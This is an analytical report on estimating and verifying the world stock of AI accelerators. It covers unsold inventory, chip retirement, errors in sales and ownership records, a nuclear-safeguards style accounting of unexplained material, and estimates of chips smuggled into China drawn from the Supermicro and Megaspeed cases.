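### Finished chips that nobody has bought

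The largest known stocks of unsold chips are the 600,000 to 700,000 H20s stranded in April 2025 and the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of that year. Measured in H100e, the H200 stock was about seven times as large.

Companies publish the value of their inventory but rarely the number of chips in it. Accounting rules value inventory at what it cost to make, so the conversion uses production cost:

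chips = inventory value × share that is AI chips ÷ production cost per chip

Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s. If that covered 600,000 to 700,000 chips, each cost $2,700 to $3,200 to produce, which agrees with Epoch AI's cost model. Dividing the write-off by the selling price of about $12,000 would give only 158,000 chips.

The same method gives a rough count of the finished chips in Nvidia's January 2026 accounts, which valued finished goods at $8.8 billion. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of Nvidia's inventory to data-centre GPUs and puts the production cost of an H200 at $3,480. It assumes that the finished chips other than H200s were about three quarters B300s and one quarter B200s. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make. A B300 costs about $8,200, which includes its extra memory at $15 per gigabyte and an allowance for failed packages. The average cost for this mix of B300s and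 B200s is therefore about $7,750 per chip.

AI chips: $8.8 billion × 0.75 = $6.6 billion

H200s: 700,000 × $3,480 = $2.4 billion

B200s and B300s: ($6.6 billion − $2.4 billion) ÷ $7,750 = about 540,000

Together these chips come to about 2.1 million H100e, a tenth of everything the tracked designers had ever sold. Nvidia also had $8.8 billion of unfinished products, which the same method estimates contained parts for at least 840,000 more accelerators. This is a minimum because an unfinished chip has cost less than a finished one. Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of the unfinished chips had reached packaging. If so, Nvidia could have completed most of them within two months.

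The result depends on which chips are in stock. The $2.4 billion of H200s amounted to 700,000 H100e, but the same value of H20s would have amounted to only about 125,000. AMD's inventory is harder to convert, because AMD also makes server processors and doesn't separate them from AI chips in its inventory figures. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips made up 15 to 70 percent of AMD's $2.5 billion of finished goods in March 2026. That range alone makes the number of chips uncertain by a factor of almost five.

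A verifier must also avoid counting a chip both as inventory and as a later sale. Epoch AI leaves out AMD's unfinished chips because its estimate of early 2026 sales already includes most of them. Outside partners handle manufacturing for Google and Amazon, so unshipped chips don't appear in either company's accounts. A declaration scheme would have to include those partners.

Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, publishes its production and sales figures. It made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436, so 10,237 went into stock. But its published growth rates imply that in 2024 it made 25,042 and sold 38,943. Cambricon's totals cover all its products, so the extra 13,901 probably came from stock built up before 2024, though Epoch AI assumes they were cheap chips for small devices. A verifier who began counting in January 2024 and assumed no opening stock would have concluded that Cambricon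 sold 13,901 more chips that year than it had.

### Retired, broken and written-off chips

Estimates of how long AI chips last vary widely. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, relays a claim by an unnamed Google architect that they last one to three years. Goedecke, a blogger, collects evidence for much longer lives. Google has said that some of its eight-year-old AI chips are still in full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also lengthened the period over which their accounts spread the cost of servers, from three or four years to six. But these schedules are forecasts, and longer ones increase reported profits.

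Aging had taken little computing power out of use by the end of 2025, so ignoring retirement was reasonable for that year, but it won't be for long. Epoch AI's sales figures imply that if every chip had stopped working exactly three years after its sale, the world would have lost about 280,000 H100e of the chips sold since the start of 2022, or 1.4 percent of the total. The same rule would remove another 1.3 million H100e in 2026 and about 5 million in 2027, when the much larger number of chips sold in 2024 turn three.

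Failures are harder to estimate because they also affect new chips. *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers* cites an analysis of Meta's Llama 3 training run that implies an annual failure rate of about 9 percent. At that rate, 1.8 million of 20 million H100e would fail each year. But a fault that interrupts a training run doesn't necessarily destroy the chip, and operators can repair or replace parts. Goedecke also found someone who reported that an academic cluster had lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years, or under 4 percent a year.

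A Meta study of 24,000 A100s over 11 months is probably better evidence. *GPU Useful Life*, an anonymous compilation, cites it as showing low physical failure rates for individual GPUs. The compilation also attributes to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis a claim that 15 percent of newly installed Blackwell chips had to go back to the manufacturer. If that held for the 3 million Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025, customers would have returned 450,000 chips, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. A verifier would need to know how many of them Nvidia repaired, replaced or scrapped.

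A retired chip may still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that data centres with limited power replace old chips when newer ones earn much more per kilowatt. A government running a secret project might not care about earnings, and could buy the old chips cheaply. Accounting write-offs don't prove that chips are gone either. AMD wrote off $800 million of MI308X chips, its version for China, then reversed $360 million of the write-off after it received export licenses and sold some of the chips. A verifier looking for an upper limit should subtract only chips that someone has confirmed were destroyed, and ask owners to declare other retired chips as out of service.

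### What sales and ownership records can replace

No government or company declares all its chips to a verifier, so public estimates of sales and ownership are the closest substitute. Company disclosures show how wrong these estimates can be.

The clearest failure was an estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million of them in 2024 and 2025 combined. The next month Amazon put the total at just over 1.4 million. Epoch AI now estimates about 1.1 million for 2025, in line with the Morgan Stanley forecast that had seemed too low. If a verifier had relied on the January estimate and Amazon had honestly declared 1.4 million, about 740,000 H100e would have seemed to be missing.

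Epoch AI's Nvidia estimates were too low overall. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The net undercount was about 860,000 H100e, which by luck roughly cancelled the Trainium2 overcount in the world total. That wouldn't have helped a verifier checking either company separately.

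Huang's figure for Blackwell was 6 million GPUs because he counted the two logic dies in each package separately. A company could count the same way in a declaration, and a verifier who read 6 million dies as 6 million packages would credit it with 7.6 million H100e that it didn't have. That error could hide a very large undeclared stock, so a declaration form has to specify whether a chip is a die or a package.

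The sales data also leave out some designers, including Intel, Microsoft, Meta and several start-ups. Epoch AI thinks these designers probably account for less than 10 percent of world AI compute, but that could still be up to 2.2 million H100e.

Epoch AI finds that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two thirds of the world's AI compute, so full declarations from these five companies would cover most of it. The estimates for each company are much less precise than the total, because Nvidia usually discloses only the combined share of its largest customers. Nvidia's chips account for about 12 million H100e, so an error of one percentage point in a customer's share changes its estimate by 120,000 H100e. Meta planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips in 2024, but the research firm Omdia estimated that it bought 224,000. Meta never confirmed that it followed the plan, and the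 difference of 116,000 chips is larger than a 100,000-chip cluster.

Roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips, or about 3 million H100e, belongs to owners that Epoch AI hasn't identified individually. Most of them are probably ordinary businesses. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100e. The owners include dozens of smaller companies that rent out GPUs. Nvidia also made 15 percent of its 2025 data-centre revenue from projects that governments outside the United States promote.

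This unidentified quarter can't show whether anyone made chips off the books. Epoch AI builds its ownership data by dividing its own estimate of total sales among known buyers and putting the rest under "Other". A chip that never appeared in anyone's revenue is missing from both the total and the owners' shares, so subtracting one from the other can't reveal it. To find such chips, a verifier needs a production estimate that doesn't come from sales, such as the wafer, packaging and memory estimates.

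According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI attributes ownership without strict legal criteria, which works for market research but not for verification. For example, it assigns all of the Colossus 2 data centre to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. Nvidia sells chips to cloud companies and rents some of them back. If the owner and the renter both declared the same chips, the declared total would count them twice and could hide an equal number of undeclared ones. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes Epoch AI's separate dataset on who uses compute, and a verifier would also need to record owners and users separately.

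### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have a standard way to handle this kind of remainder. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether anyone has diverted uranium or plutonium from civilian plants. The US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for*, which takes its definition from IAEA documents, gives this formula:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the material present at the start, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the amount measured at the end. The part in brackets is the amount that should be there according to the records. For chips, PB is the opening stock, X is production and imports, Y is exports and destroyed chips, PE is the stock that owners declare, and MUF is the remainder.

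The Department of Energy distinguishes plants that handle separate items from those that process material in bulk. Where operators can count items, MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. In bulk processing, inspectors expect some MUF because no measurement is exact. They combine the uncertainties in all four terms into one standard error and judge the MUF against it.

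Accelerators can be counted one by one, but an outside analyst has to estimate their number, as if they were bulk material, because the production figure comes from revenue, prices and yields. Subtracting declared chips from that estimate would leave exactly zero only by coincidence, even if nobody had hidden a chip.

In a hypothetical example, opening stock and production come to 20 million H100e with a standard error of 5 percent. Owners declare nearly all of it, with a standard error of 2 percent. If the two errors are independent, the calculation is:

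Production error: 20 million × 0.05 = 1 million

Declaration error: 20 million × 0.02 = 400,000

Combined error: √(1 million² + 400,000²) = 1.08 million

Alarm level: 1.645 × 1.08 million = 1.77 million

If errors are normally distributed and no chips are missing, a verifier who raises an alarm when the remainder exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 1.77 million H100e, has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. But if exactly 1.77 million H100e were missing, the remainder would fall below that level half the time. For the verifier to catch the missing chips 95 percent of the time, the true amount has to be another 1.77 million higher, or about 3.5 million.

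| H100e actually missing | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 6% |
| 300,000 | 9% |
| 1 million | 24% |
| 1.6 million | 44% |
| 1.77 million | 50% |
| 3.54 million | 95% |

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s hardly changes the chance that this test raises an alarm. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved chips equivalent to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China in 2024 and 2025, and the test would probably miss even the largest amount in that range.

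More accurate declarations would help little. If they were perfect, the smallest undeclared amount that could be reliably detected would fall from 3.5 million to 3.3 million. Halving the error in the production estimate instead would reduce it to 2.1 million. To detect 100,000 reliably, the combined error would have to be about 0.15 percent of the stock. An estimate based on prices and yields is unlikely to be that accurate.

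More tests also produce more false alarms. If a verifier applied the 5 percent standard to ten honest countries every year, at least one would trigger an alarm in about 40 percent of years. With a stricter standard, the verifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more hidden chips.

### Errors that repeat every quarter

The assumed production error of 5 percent could be too high if overestimates in some quarters cancel underestimates in others, but how much they cancel depends on how correlated the errors are. For eight quarters of equal production, each with a 10 percent error, the error in the total would be 3.5 percent (10 ÷ √8) if the errors were independent, 7.5 percent if the correlation between quarters were 0.5, and 10 percent if the same mistake affected all eight.

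A wrong wafer price would repeat the same percentage error every quarter. If TSMC's average 3 nm wafer cost $22,000 instead of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes, Epoch AI's count would be 10 percent too high, an overcount of 116,000 wafers in 2025. Epoch AI's count was above SemiAnalysis's in all four quarters of that year. If each difference had been equally likely to go either way, this would happen only one time in 16, so at least part of the error probably repeats.

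The price of the finished accelerator matters more for estimating the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from H100s and H200s outside China. That is 4.2 million chips at an average price of $30,000, but about 5 million at $25,000. Using the wrong one of these prices could therefore shift the estimate by about 800,000 H100e over the whole generation. More quarters of revenue data wouldn't reveal the error, but a disclosure like Huang's can, because it gives the number of chips directly.

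A verifier shouldn't add up the published intervals for each quarter as if they were independent. The total would look far more precise than it is, and the verifier would set the alarm level too low.

### The unexplained memory of 2025

A verifier can also work out a remainder for each component. The 10 percent of 2025 HBM that the four largest American designers didn't use was worth about $3.5 billion. At $15 per gigabyte, and with the packaging yields used earlier for each chip, that is enough memory for any one of these:

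| Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 970,000 | 2.5 million |
| B300 | 650,000 | 1.6 million |
| H200 | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |

Making the B200s would also have required packaging. Chips from the same four designers account for all but about 13 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. The unexplained 84,000 wafers would have been enough for about 940,000 B200s. A hidden producer would have needed nearly all the unexplained memory and packaging to make 2.4 million H100e in a year, unless it could package chips elsewhere.

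Much of the $3.5 billion probably has innocent explanations. Other designers bought some of the memory. Cambricon's main chip carries 80 GB of HBM, so its entire 2025 output would explain at most about $150 million. Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners probably held more of the memory in stock. Epoch AI doesn't model these stocks, which could be substantial. Some of the remainder may also reflect error in the estimate. TrendForce puts the four designers' combined share at 95 percent, which would cut the unexplained memory in half.

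Epoch AI's simulations gave a negative remainder for HBM about 5 percent of the time. If the errors are roughly symmetrical, there is also about a 5 percent chance that the true remainder was above 20 percent of supply, twice the central estimate. That would be enough memory for B200s totaling almost 5 million H100-equivalents. A verifier should keep the impossible negative results rather than round them to zero, because they show how large the errors are.

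Chinese stockpiling in late 2024 shows how hard it is to recognize a real diversion from the remainder alone. Epoch AI could not attribute about $2.65 billion of the HBM supplied in the fourth quarter, or 36 percent of the total. Samsung's December shipments to China were worth an estimated $1.3 to $1.7 billion, roughly half to two-thirds of the unattributed amount. When US controls took effect, the remainder fell to 15 percent. Epoch AI reasonably treats this drop as evidence that the remainder contains real information.

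But the unexplained share had been between 32 and 36 percent throughout 2024, so the final quarter's share wasn't unusual. In dollars, the remainder rose by about $1 billion from the previous quarter, while the whole HBM market grew by $2.6 billion. A verifier without reports of Samsung's shipments could easily have attributed the increase to market growth.

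## Smuggling and second-hand sales

Smuggling changes who holds chips but not how many exist. A ceiling on world production therefore still holds however many chips are smuggled, while a ceiling on one country's chips can be far too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but about a third of China's. By Epoch AI's figures, legal imports and domestic production together gave China roughly 1.2 million H100e. A verifier who counted only those would have missed smuggled computing power equal to more than half of that total.

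A world count can also go wrong when the verifier subtracts declared chips. Suppose a company in a third country imports 200,000 accelerators, secretly sends 50,000 to China and continues to declare all 200,000. The world remainder is then zero, although someone in China holds 50,000 undeclared chips. If the company had declared only the 150,000 it still held, the remainder would have been 50,000. The ceiling holds in both cases, but the remainder is reliable only if the declarations are accurate.

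### Diverted chips

Epoch AI estimates smuggling in two ways. It counts chips leaving legal supply chains and, separately, chips on sale in China, because nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages.

The count of diverted chips starts with a list of public allegations from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and press investigations. It leaves out attempts known to have failed. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The rows below add up to slightly different totals because of rounding.

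| Alleged source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Eight smaller cases | 13,000 | 13,000 |

Two cases, involving the American server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of the computing power on the list. Nobody has published a full count of the chips that reached China in either case.

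Epoch AI then discounts the allegations. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. It also applies a general accuracy rate to the reports, with a median of 80 percent. Finally, it scales the result up for smuggling that nobody has detected, using a median detection rate of 25 percent. With the midpoint for each of the two big cases, the calculation is roughly:

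Reached China: 106,000 + 56,000 + 28,000 = 190,000 H100e

Accurately reported: 190,000 × 0.80 = 152,000 H100e

Including undetected cases: 152,000 ÷ 0.25 = 608,000 H100e

Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 530,000, so it presumably discounts some cases more heavily than these midpoints do. Its 90% interval is 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### The detection rate

Most of that interval comes from the detection rate. The table repeats the last step with other rates.

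| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% interval of 10 to 80 percent for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. The footnote fits the published results better. Raising the detection rate from 25 to 80 percent would by itself lower the median from 530,000 to 166,000, which is below the reported lower end of 180,000. The other uncertainties should push the lower end down further. The discrepancy hardly affects a verifier who wants an upper limit, because that limit depends on the low end of the detection rate, which is 10 percent in both ranges.

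The median detection rate of 25 percent rests partly on analogies. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud, and argues that chip smuggling resembles these more than drug smuggling because it leaves financial records. Catching a repeat offender can also expose years of earlier shipments. These are fair reasons to expect a higher detection rate than for drugs, but they don't establish that it is 25 percent.

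The enforcement budget suggests a lower rate. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, found that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. BIS spent $55 million on export enforcement in 2024. They estimate that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases.

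The detection rate is also unlikely to be the same for all cases, because a scheme that moves billions of dollars of servers is probably easier to find than a broker who sells a few dozen cards. If investigators had found 80 percent of the smuggling on the scale of Supermicro and Megaspeed but only 10 percent of the rest, the same discounted allegations would imply about 390,000 H100e instead of 610,000. But one more undiscovered scheme as large as the alleged Supermicro one would add as many as 141,000 H100e.

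### Chips on sale in China

The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters supplied most of the evidence. *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and contacted 25 of them. A month later *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000.

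For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. Both ranges are very lopsided, so the natural midpoint is the geometric one:

Sellers: √(38 × 150) = about 75

Chips per seller: √(204 × 12,000) = about 1,560

Total: 75 × 1,560 = about 117,000 chips a year

This total assumes that every seller has the same volume. If volumes vary independently and follow a lognormal distribution, a few very large sellers raise the average to about 2,700 chips per seller and the total to about 200,000. Epoch AI's model falls between these two cases, with some variation shared by all sellers and some specific to each. It then adds the chips that buyers obtain without a broker. With the brokers' share set at 82 percent, the two totals rise to roughly 140,000 and 250,000.

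For 2025, Epoch AI widens its range for the number of sellers to 20 to 200, because reporters published fewer counts. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that over $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold in those months, almost $400 million of them through one seller, Gate of the Era.

For the two years together, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its weakest input is volume per seller, because few sellers gave figures and the largest ones dominate the total. Chips may also be counted twice if one broker sells to another, because both can truthfully report them as sales.

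### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the seller-based estimate of 700,000 than to the diversion-based estimate of 530,000, because both distributions have a long upper tail. When a simulation averages random draws from each, high draws raise the average more than low draws reduce it.

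The averaging also narrows the interval, since an error in one estimate often offsets an error in the other. Independent lognormal draws with weights of 60 and 40 percent nearly reproduce Epoch AI's result. If the errors always moved together, the same weights would give a median of about 600,000 and an interval of 200,000 to 1.9 million.

The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because the two estimates share evidence. Five of the twelve alleged diversion cases also appear on the list of sales in China, and even cases with different names may involve the same chips. US prosecutors allege that $510 million of Supermicro servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so those servers could have sold for $765 million to $1 billion. That is close to the total the *Financial Times* counted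 from April to July. The overlap can't be complete, because the newspaper also mentioned Dell and Asus servers, but it could be large.

A verifier setting a ceiling on China's chips should therefore allow for at least 1.9 million H100e of smuggled chips through 2025, or 2.3 million to cover the upper end of the sales estimate.

### CNAS and ChinaTalk

Two other estimates are close to Epoch AI's. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. They modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, which order large quantities from server makers and send some of them on to China. The 140,000 estimate is far higher than their October 2023 forecast, which gave smugglers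 an even chance of moving more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* took the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025, which gave 312,000 H100e. It added the two to get 452,000 H100e, about as much as the 460,000 H100e of foreign chips it estimates China had bought legally.

The table uses Epoch AI's conversions and shows 90% intervals in brackets.

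| Period | Earlier estimate (H100e) | Epoch AI (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | CNAS and ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI converts CNAS's 140,000 chips to only 103,000 H100e because it interprets the CNAS model as assuming that about a third were A100s, which are about a third as fast as H100s. ChinaTalk counted all 140,000 as H100-class chips, so its total may be almost 40,000 too high. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100e, while ChinaTalk assumed fewer.

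The three estimates are not independent, which makes their similarity less reassuring. ChinaTalk uses CNAS's figure for 2024. Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of sellers and its usual range for sales per seller from CNAS. Epoch AI's work on diversion is the most separate, but it relies on the same Supermicro indictment that ChinaTalk used for 2025. If CNAS was wrong about how much a typical seller moves, all three estimates contain that error.

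The Supermicro indictment led ChinaTalk to raise its median estimate for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Its interval for that year spans only a factor of about three, which seems too narrow for an estimate that one piece of news had just moved so far.

### The Supermicro servers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert American-built AI servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The indictment doesn't name the manufacturer, but most observers take it to be Supermicro, which is not a defendant. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* describes an alleged scheme in which a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and brokers repacked them in unmarked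 boxes and shipped them to China.

Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers went to China during those weeks of April and May 2025, the only period for which they give a specific value. At Epoch AI's average price and mix of chips, that is about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e. The full $2.5 billion would be 141,000 H100e. The $510 million is a minimum for a few weeks, so it would be a poor estimate of the whole scheme. Prosecutors also allege that most of the servers the company ordered went to China, so Epoch AI assumes at least half did.

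The alleged cover-up matters as much to a verifier as the quantities. The supplier's records placed the servers with the Southeast Asian buyer, and prosecutors say the conspirators staged a warehouse to match, filling it with thousands of dummy servers and using a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial-number stickers. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the staging to December 2025, when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect servers that had allegedly already gone to China. An inspector who only compared stickers with a list could have recorded every missing server as present. A check that queries the chips themselves would be harder to fool.

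One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. His plea makes the diversion much harder to doubt, but it doesn't settle how many servers reached China. Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, remains a fugitive. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Ron Patel, 2026) reports that the court has moved Liaw's trial to March 2027. Evidence at that trial could give a firmer count of the servers.

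Grunewald and Fist describe an investigation by *The Information* into a Chinese company's $120 million order for about 2,400 H100s. A Malaysian broker helped the buyer set up a shell company with its own website, and rented data-centre space to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. Some weeks later the chips left for China. An inspection before then would have found real chips in the right place, but its record would soon have been out of date.

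### Megaspeed

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. The Megaspeed case began with this gap of about 50,000 GPUs, or 37 percent of the imports.

This method applies the previous section's accounting to one company and has the same weakness. The 50,000 GPUs missing from the catalogue were not necessarily smuggled, since some could have been in storage, in transit, or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch AI's range of zero to 50,000 allows for this, but the case still has a large effect on its total. Because of the scaling for undetected smuggling, each H100e in the discounted allegations adds about 3.2 H100e to the estimate. The rough calculation above would fall from 608,000 H100e to about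 430,000 if Megaspeed had diverted nothing, and rise to almost 790,000 if it had diverted all 50,000 GPUs.

Because the method assumes a fixed detection rate, clearing one company would also lower the estimate of undetected smuggling by others. This is an odd result and a good reason not to rely on the central figure.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia's trade ministry had found no illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. The ministry has since rejected part of that account, saying that routine visits to data centres don't amount to clearance and that it was working with Malaysian customs to find out whether chips had left the country, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

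Customs may have little information for detecting smuggled chips. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, and it began requiring one to export high-performance American chips only in July 2025. *The New York Times* found trade records of more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, from June 2024 to June 2025. Anything re-exported during that period would have needed no such permit.

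In November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice departments published an account of their investigation into Megaspeed, and Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) gives the timeline. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials that June. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges in their statement.

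A week later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule, which cites a "significant risk" of diversion but no actual diversion. Alibaba called the listing of its Singapore subsidiary a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026) relays a more direct allegation from *The Wall Street Journal*, that some of Megaspeed's servers went from Malaysia to a Shanghai company, Century Litong. The newspaper also reported that Li Ming, whom Singapore has charged with fraud over other servers, was deeply involved in running Megaspeed. Epoch AI lists Li and Megaspeed as separate cases. If some of Li's 5,600 chips were also among Megaspeed's imports, the list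 counts them twice, but the error would be at most 2 percent of the total.

The best new evidence may come from Megaspeed, which says it has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs. The inventory's value will depend on whether the firm identifies each chip electronically and publishes the result. A published list of serial numbers that Nvidia could match against its sales would settle most of the question.

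### Enforcement in late 2026

According to the Megaspeed statement, US authorities have charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. In its own case, Singapore brought further fraud and money-laundering charges against four people in mid-2026, and new charges against four companies, according to Hsiao (2026), *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that Singapore charged a fifth person in November over the purchase of 917 servers.

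At the usual eight GPUs per server, 917 servers would hold about 7,300 chips. They may already be on Epoch AI's list. In 2025 Singaporean prosecutors valued their case at $390 million, which equals the sum of the list's Li Ming and Aperia entries. Even if all the servers were new to the list and held H100s, they would increase the alleged total by less than 3 percent. The prosecutors haven't shown that the servers in Li's case went to China. They allege that he shipped them to Malaysia and then to a third destination that they haven't identified.

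It's hard to tell whether new cases should raise an estimate of smuggling, because they could reflect either more smuggling or better detection. If investigators are now finding a larger share of it, the total could be unchanged or even lower. ChinaTalk treated the Supermicro indictment as evidence of more smuggling, which is reasonable for a case of that size. But about two dozen people had been charged in two countries by the end of 2026, so a detection rate chosen early that year could be out of date.

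New US rules may also shift smuggling to other countries. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a November 2026 rule that requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule should produce better records of who first receives a chip in those five countries, but smugglers can use others. India isn't one of the five, and Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

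### Online listings

For the last months of 2024 there is also a direct, if unreliable, count of chips for sale. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for export-controlled servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers on one of the sites, the forum Baidu Tieba, said how much stock they had. It averaged about 1,200 GPUs for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. Applying these averages to every listing gives:

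57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 GPUs

Grunewald and Fist round this to 100,000 and warn that the data are patchy. Some listings were probably fake or for counterfeit goods, and sellers who state their stock may exaggerate it to attract buyers. Several brokers may also have advertised the same chips. The estimate could also be too low, because large deals rarely appear online. Big buyers get better prices by negotiating directly with suppliers.

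The listings also do not fit well with Grunewald and Fist's estimate for the year. If sellers held 100,000 chips in stock and sold 140,000 a year, the average chip would have been in stock for about nine months. That seems too long for scarce chips that buyers could get within weeks at prices not much above American ones. Either the listings overstate the stock or the annual figure is too low. The listings are better evidence that the market existed than of its size, and Grunewald and Fist use them that way too.

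### Resale and repair

Smuggling estimates mostly concern new chips, which at least have a first buyer on record. Chip makers know little about what happens to the chips after that first sale. Nvidia usually sells to server makers, which sell to cloud companies and other users, sometimes through several distributors. Grunewald and Fist think most smuggling happens after the distributors have sold the chips. They also argue that US law gives exporters an incentive not to investigate too closely, because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. Reselling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so sellers there have no reason to report sales to anyone abroad.

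Small gaps in the reporting of second-hand sales add up. Suppose 10 percent of chips change hands each year and owners report four out of five of those sales. Two percent of ownership records would then become wrong each year, and almost 10 percent would be wrong after five years. In a stock of 20 million H100e, about 1.9 million would be listed under the wrong owner. Nearly all of the unreported sales could be innocent, but a verifier looking for a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would have to sort through them.

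Retired data-centre chips will make this harder. On the sales figures used in the previous section, chips totalling about 5 million H100e turn three years old in 2027. If operators sold a tenth of those chips and a tenth of the chips sold went unrecorded, 50,000 H100e would become untracked in one year. Resale requires no new production, so limits on wafers and memory can't reveal it. Some smuggled chips may already have been second-hand. The A100 went on sale in 2020, and both CNAS and Epoch AI assume that A100s were among the chips smuggled in 2024.

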